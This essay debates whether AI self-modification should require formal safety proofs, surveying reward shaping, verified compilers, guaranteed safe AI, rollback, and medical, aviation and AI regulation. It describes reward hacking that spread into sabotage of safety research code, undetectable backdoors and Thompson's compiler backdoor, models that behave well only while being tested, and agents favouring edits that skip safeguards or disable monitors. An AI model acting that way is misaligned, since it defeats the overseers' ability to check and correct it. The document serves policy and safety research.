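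The bonus in the new reward looks harmless. After each edit to the code, the model receives a bonus equal to the change in the share of tests that pass, so an edit that raises the share from 20% to 50% earns 0.3. Over a whole attempt, these bonuses add up to the final share minus the starting share.

Suppose two strategies both start with no tests passing. Strategy A gets every test to pass in 40% of attempts and none in the rest. Strategy B always gets 90% of the tests to pass but never all of them. Under the old reward, A earns 0.4 on average and B earns nothing. Under the new one, A earns 0.8 and B earns 0.9. The new reward ranks B above A even though B never finishes the job, so a gate that requires the ranking to stay the same rejects the edit.

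The agent can repair the edit with a theorem from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Let Φ(s) be the share of tests passing in state s, except that Φ counts as zero once the attempt is over. Each bonus is Φ(new state) − Φ(old state). In the sum, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

**total bonus = 0 − Φ(starting state).**

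The last step subtracts whatever credit the model has built up, so the model's actions can't change the total credit. Strategies A and B return to 0.4 and 0. The model still gets early signals about which edits helped, and the gate can accept the reward with a proof that the ranking of all strategies stays the same.

This is about as much as anyone can prove about the reward, and it doesn't show whether the old ranking was a good one. Both rewards pay for passing tests, so a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers gets the full reward. Training also rarely finds the best strategy, and the early signals may lead it to a different strategy than before.

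The effect on the model's character can be larger still. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on the tests in its coding environments during training. It then misbehaved in unrelated ways, and in one evaluation it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. When the researchers changed the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward function was the same in both cases, so a proof about the reward could not have distinguished them.

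Evaluation can also miss backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find by querying the model. For one simple type of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data, and the trainer can plant it by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A pipeline gate should therefore also fix the source of these numbers, a requirement that is easy to specify but hard to check afterwards.

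The laboratory should also evaluate the two parts of the edit separately. If it trains one model with both and the result is worse, it can't tell which part was responsible. It could first train small models with the old reward, using several random seeds for each kernel, and adopt the new kernel if the two groups turn out alike. It could then compare the new reward with the old one, using the same kernel for both.

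## Should developers be required to prove self-modifications safe?

Nobody knows how to prove that a newly trained model is honest, so a law requiring such a proof for every self-modification would stop AI systems from training their successors. The law could instead cover only changes to spending limits and permissions, which are a small part of the scaffold. Supporters of a proof requirement disagree about which changes it should cover. Others would rely on tests and the ability to undo changes, and some would ban autonomous self-modification.

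### How small risks add up

The main argument for proving every change is the one Yudkowsky gave in 2013, that small risks accumulate. Suppose an agent makes a million changes to itself, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is

**(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.**

A catastrophe is therefore more likely than not. A million changes is plausible, since a thousand agents that each make three edits a day would reach that number within a year. To keep the total risk below 1%, each change could carry a risk of only about one in 100 million. Confirming such a low risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests of every change without a failure.

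The 37% figure assumes that the failures are independent. If they share a cause, such as one flaw in the program that installs edits, they tend to happen together, and the chance of avoiding them all can be much higher.

A proof can keep the total risk from growing with the number of changes. Computer scientist Adam Chlipala explains how in his blog post *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (2026). His example is a compiler that repeatedly compiles itself, becoming faster each time. Suppose someone has proved that the compiler preserves the behavior of every program it compiles. The compiler is a program too, so the theorem applies when it compiles its own source code. The new compiler therefore behaves like the old one, so the theorem holds for it as well. By induction, one proof covers every round.

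The same theorem rules out an attack that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in 1984, which hides a backdoor in a program whose source code is clean. The attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts the backdoor whenever it compiles that program, and copies the alteration whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker then deletes the alteration from the compiler's source code. Every later compiler still contains the alteration, and nobody can find it by reading source code. A compiler that satisfies Chlipala's theorem can't do this, because a program with an added backdoor doesn't behave like its source.

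An agent's self-modifications are usually meant to change what it does as well as how fast it does it, so most could not be proved to leave its behavior unchanged. They would instead need a proof that they preserve a specified invariant and keep the check that requires proofs for later edits.

### Hardware that runs only proved code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to build computer chips that will not run any program without a proof that it meets the chip's safety rules. An agent could rewrite itself freely, but each new version would need a new proof before it could run. AI systems could write the code and the proofs but not the checker, and people would remain in charge of the specifications. Changing the rules would require a set procedure, such as a vote. The chips would also constrain people who download a model and run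 it themselves, whom a law aimed at large companies would not cover.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that anything less than a proof of safety leaves an opening for an attacker. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems) that if no proof exists, there must be some way to break the system, and a powerful AI may find it. This holds for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but the proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Just 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody can find or write down a proof, and a strict mandate would ban it.

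The proposal would also exclude most of today's AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because language models look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would translate what a network has learned into ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes a small success. A network learned to add binary numbers, an automatic tool extracted its method as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the method adds all numbers correctly.

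Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing library Hypothesis, doubts that this will scale. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he predicts that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark's example is weak evidence against his prediction, because people already knew how to program addition.

Tegmark nevertheless thinks artificial general intelligence should be illegal without provable, or at least quantitative, limits on its risks, just as a company can't sell a drug without figures on its side effects. Quantitative limits could rest on statistical evidence, so even this proposal would not always require a formal proof.

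### Errors that every proof shares

Proving that every change meets a specification does not catch errors in the specification itself. Chlipala gives the example of an email server whose specification lets it list an employee's messages in any order, which seems harmless and helps it run faster. A server could satisfy this specification while ordering the messages according to what is in the boss's inbox, which could reveal something about the boss's mail to the employee. Requiring a fixed order prevents this leak, but the server's response time can also depend on the boss's mail and reveal information about it.

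This changes how risk accumulates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a specification fails to exclude some dangerous behaviour, and that if it does fail, each proved change has a one-in-100,000 chance of introducing that behaviour. Over a million changes, a flawed specification would almost certainly let the behaviour in, so the total risk is about 10%. It can't exceed 10% however many changes the agent makes, which is a real advantage over 63%. But lowering it requires someone to find the gap in the specification, because more proofs under the same specification won't help.

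An agent may also find the gap sooner than it would by chance. If skipping a safeguard raises the agent's score, the search for better versions will favour edits that skip it.

Chlipala proposes giving the system less freedom. People would define a list of acceptable behaviours, each specified in every detail that matters, and the system would choose one. Its designers might not predict which one it would choose, but they would know how it would behave after that. This approach suits compilers, where it has already helped to prevent timing leaks. For an agent that does open-ended work, most of the difficulty would be in writing the list.

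### Proofs about the outside world

A more flexible proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what nobody knows for certain.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
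- **A verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. It may produce a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their system is safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

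In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

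Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the world models. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting what an unknown virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A commenter under Dickson's post replied that the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. This guarantee only requires comparing each order with a list, which can't include a virus that nobody has thought of yet.

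Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, gives a more general answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model can be true without being exact. If it only predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it doesn't need to predict the exact temperature or start from complete data. The system can also compare its predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup controller when they differ. The verifier then only has to look a few steps ahead to show that the backup could still recover from wherever the AI takes the system next.

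This works when a rough limit is still useful, as it is for temperature, but less well for a chatbot with millions of readers. A model that accounted for everything those readers might do would have to allow almost any outcome, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. Ammann doesn't promise success and argues only that the approach deserves serious investment. That is a good case for research funding, but a legal requirement would need methods that already work.

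Dickson's objections are much weaker against proofs about scaffolds, because scaffolds are software. They still apply where the software interacts with the outside world, as with the hidden tokens that could break the spending limit.

### Proof for a few invariants

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support verifying important code, so a requirement limited to a few invariants starts with wider agreement. In *Structural Backpressure Beats Smarter Agents*, Reuben Brooks makes the case with an example from ordinary software. Everyone agrees that one customer shouldn't be able to read another's data, yet broken access control is the top category on a standard list of web security risks. Brooks blames developers' practice of keeping the rule in a prompt, a review checklist or people's memories, which means everyone who edits the code has to remember it. With AI writing most of the code, Brooks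 considers this hopeless and would put such rules into checks that run automatically.

Chlipala helps explain why a few invariants are easier to prove than full correctness. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, he distinguishes proofs that a program computes exactly the right thing from proofs that it stays within its part of a larger system. Proofs of exact correctness usually take the most work and depend on details that only the program's author understands. Type systems can establish many isolation properties almost automatically, as they do for permissions in L3M. A proof before installation can also add less overhead than a sandbox that monitors the program continuously, and it avoids the risk of the sandbox unexpectedly halting the program in the middle of its work.

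Writing the rules in logic also helps when nobody reads the code. In another post, Chlipala argues that once AI systems routinely regenerate a program without human review, natural language is too ambiguous to be the only record of what the program must do.

The weakness of this approach is that risks the invariants leave out still accumulate over a million changes. A legislature that required strict invariants might also reduce performance, as L3M's restrictions did.

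### Tests, review and rollback without proof

Tests can support the many useful edits whose benefit can't be proved, and Hatfield-Dodds gives a reason to prefer tests even for safety. A proof that a program meets its specification closes only one of the gaps between the property people want, the specification, the program and reality. His own library skips the specification and uses random inputs to test the program directly against properties that should always hold. He also thinks a world model mostly moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather developers spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking whether it would.

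The best reply to the argument from accumulated risk is that developers can undo changes. If monitoring and rollback reverse 99% of harmful changes before they cause permanent damage, the risk of catastrophe per change falls from one in a million to one in 100 million, and the total risk over a million changes falls from 63% to 1%.

Relying on rollback assumes that the harm is reversible and that the change doesn't affect the monitoring. Restoring earlier code doesn't make a leaked secret private again, and an edit that disables the monitor also removes the protection against later edits. Developers who rely on rollback therefore have a strong reason to keep the monitor and the stored versions where the agent can't change them, and a proof that it can't would be useful.

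Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that testing can miss failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that recognises a test can also behave well until the test ends. Test results hold only for similar conditions, so a long record of safe changes is weaker evidence once the agent has changed a great deal.

### No autonomous self-modification

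Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, would not let fully autonomous self-improvement begin. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he calls it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity." He worries that because AI works much faster than people, research will accelerate as AI does more of it, leaving people less time to notice a mistake.

Huxiu's Chinese commentary *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI Starts Building Itself", 2026) argues that regulators usually respond to danger as it grows, but self-improving AI might not give them time to do so. Market competition also discourages caution. According to the commentary, no leading AI company had voluntarily slowed its model development because of risk warnings as of July 2026.

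A ban also doesn't depend on anyone writing a good specification or choosing the right test. This matters because, as Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), there aren't yet clear frameworks for thinking about where self-improvement would probably lead. If nobody can describe the likely outcomes, developers can't know which invariants would prevent the bad ones.

Deciding what a ban should cover is much harder. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Fortune that people have used models for years to write code for the next generation of models. L3M's agents write small tools for themselves, which are also self-modifications. Aguirre objects to full autonomy, so a ban could allow edits that a person approves. But a person who approves hundreds of edits a day without reading them adds little protection. A ban in one country could also leave developers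 elsewhere free to continue. Conitzer analyses this situation as a game in which each party decides whether to start while another faces the same decision.

### How medicine and aviation approve changes

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft already deal with software that changes after approval, and neither group requires formal proofs.

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that the manufacturer use the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation of testing includes the results that a change must achieve. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application,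 as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. A plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from new hospitals and install the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of the strokes in a protected test set. The plan wouldn't cover a new feature that recommends treatment. This is close to a statistical gate whose rules a regulator approves before anyone sees the results.

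Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. It sets more objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet some of these objectives with formal proofs in place of certain tests and reviews. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some unit tests for the A380.

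Under DO-333, a developer who chooses proofs must use a notation with a precise meaning and a method that never reports a false property as true, and must justify every assumption. Some tests on the actual hardware are still necessary. When approved software changes, the developer works out which parts the change affects and verifies them again.

The FDA's approach gives developers advance approval for a range of changes, while DO-333 gives them credit for better evidence. AI regulators could combine the two, for example by approving a broad class of scaffold edits in advance if the developer proves that those edits can't affect permissions or monitoring. This would encourage proofs without banning every system that lacks them.

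### AI rules in December 2026

None of the main AI rules or proposals demands a formal proof before an AI system changes itself.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These are measures for evaluation and punishment, and most would take 18 months to start.

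The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closer to Aguirre's position. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason (November 2026). Congress has not passed it. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

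The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the FDA's plans, the Act also makes allowance for changes that the provider defined in advance. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, such changes don't require a new assessment, provided that the original assessment covered them.

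Companies' own frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework counts self-improvement as critical if, for example, AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which could include a proof but doesn't have to.

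The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, is trying to define such thresholds more clearly with an initial grant of $875,000. It points out that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish self-improvement from routine AI development and which set-ups need stronger safeguards. The institute is developing its guidance with companies and researchers but cannot enforce it.

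### What a mandate would need

A law that required proofs would first have to define which changes it covers. It would be better to define them by effect, covering any change that could alter what an agent may spend or access, how it installs edits, or how others monitor it. A developer could then exempt most other edits by proving once that they can't affect these things. A law that covered every self-modification would require a proof even for a note that an agent adds to its memory, and a developer could avoid a law based on a list of files by moving code to another file.

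The scope could also depend on how much of the work AI does. Huxiu's commentary proposes five tiers:

| What the AI does | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Assists with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| Forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and outside tests |
| Carries out most of the research | A special licence and continuous audits |
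| Improves itself in a complete loop | No unsupervised development; experiments only with the strictest safeguards and international evaluation |

The proposal doesn't mention proofs, but they would fit in the third tier, where an agent can change its own structure and people still set its limits.

Someone also has to own the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the specification to people, and Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide together how much risk to accept. A legislature can decide that no agent may increase its own permissions, but it can't define "permission" for every scaffold. The developer would have to write that definition, and a regulator could approve it in advance, as the FDA does with change plans. The agent must not control the definition or its approval, for the same reason that L3M separates the owner of a specification from the agent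 that optimises the system.

A computer can recheck the proofs, so an auditor would mainly judge the specification and the assumptions. The auditor would also have to confirm that the company is running the version the proofs cover. Dickson notes that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell. A company could record a cryptographic fingerprint of every version it installs, and the auditor could compare these records with the software on randomly chosen machines. Auditors would need far more access than companies usually grant, and METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how much companies may want to keep private.

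Finally, a mandate needs a rule for urgent fixes, since a new security hole may not leave time for a proof. An agent could return to the last proved version, unless that version has the same hole. Airlines did something similar in November 2025, after Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data in some A320-family aircraft. European regulators required a fix before the next flight, and most of the roughly 6,000 affected aircraft went back to an earlier version of the software.

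A fix that only removes permissions needs no waiting period, because a tool like Cedar's can confirm within seconds that this is all it does. For other emergencies, a person whom the agent doesn't control could install an unproved fix for a limited time, perhaps 72 hours. If no proof arrived by then, the gate would switch off the affected feature rather than restore the old code, which would bring back the vulnerability. The agent must not be able to declare an emergency, or it could use the exception to avoid the gate.
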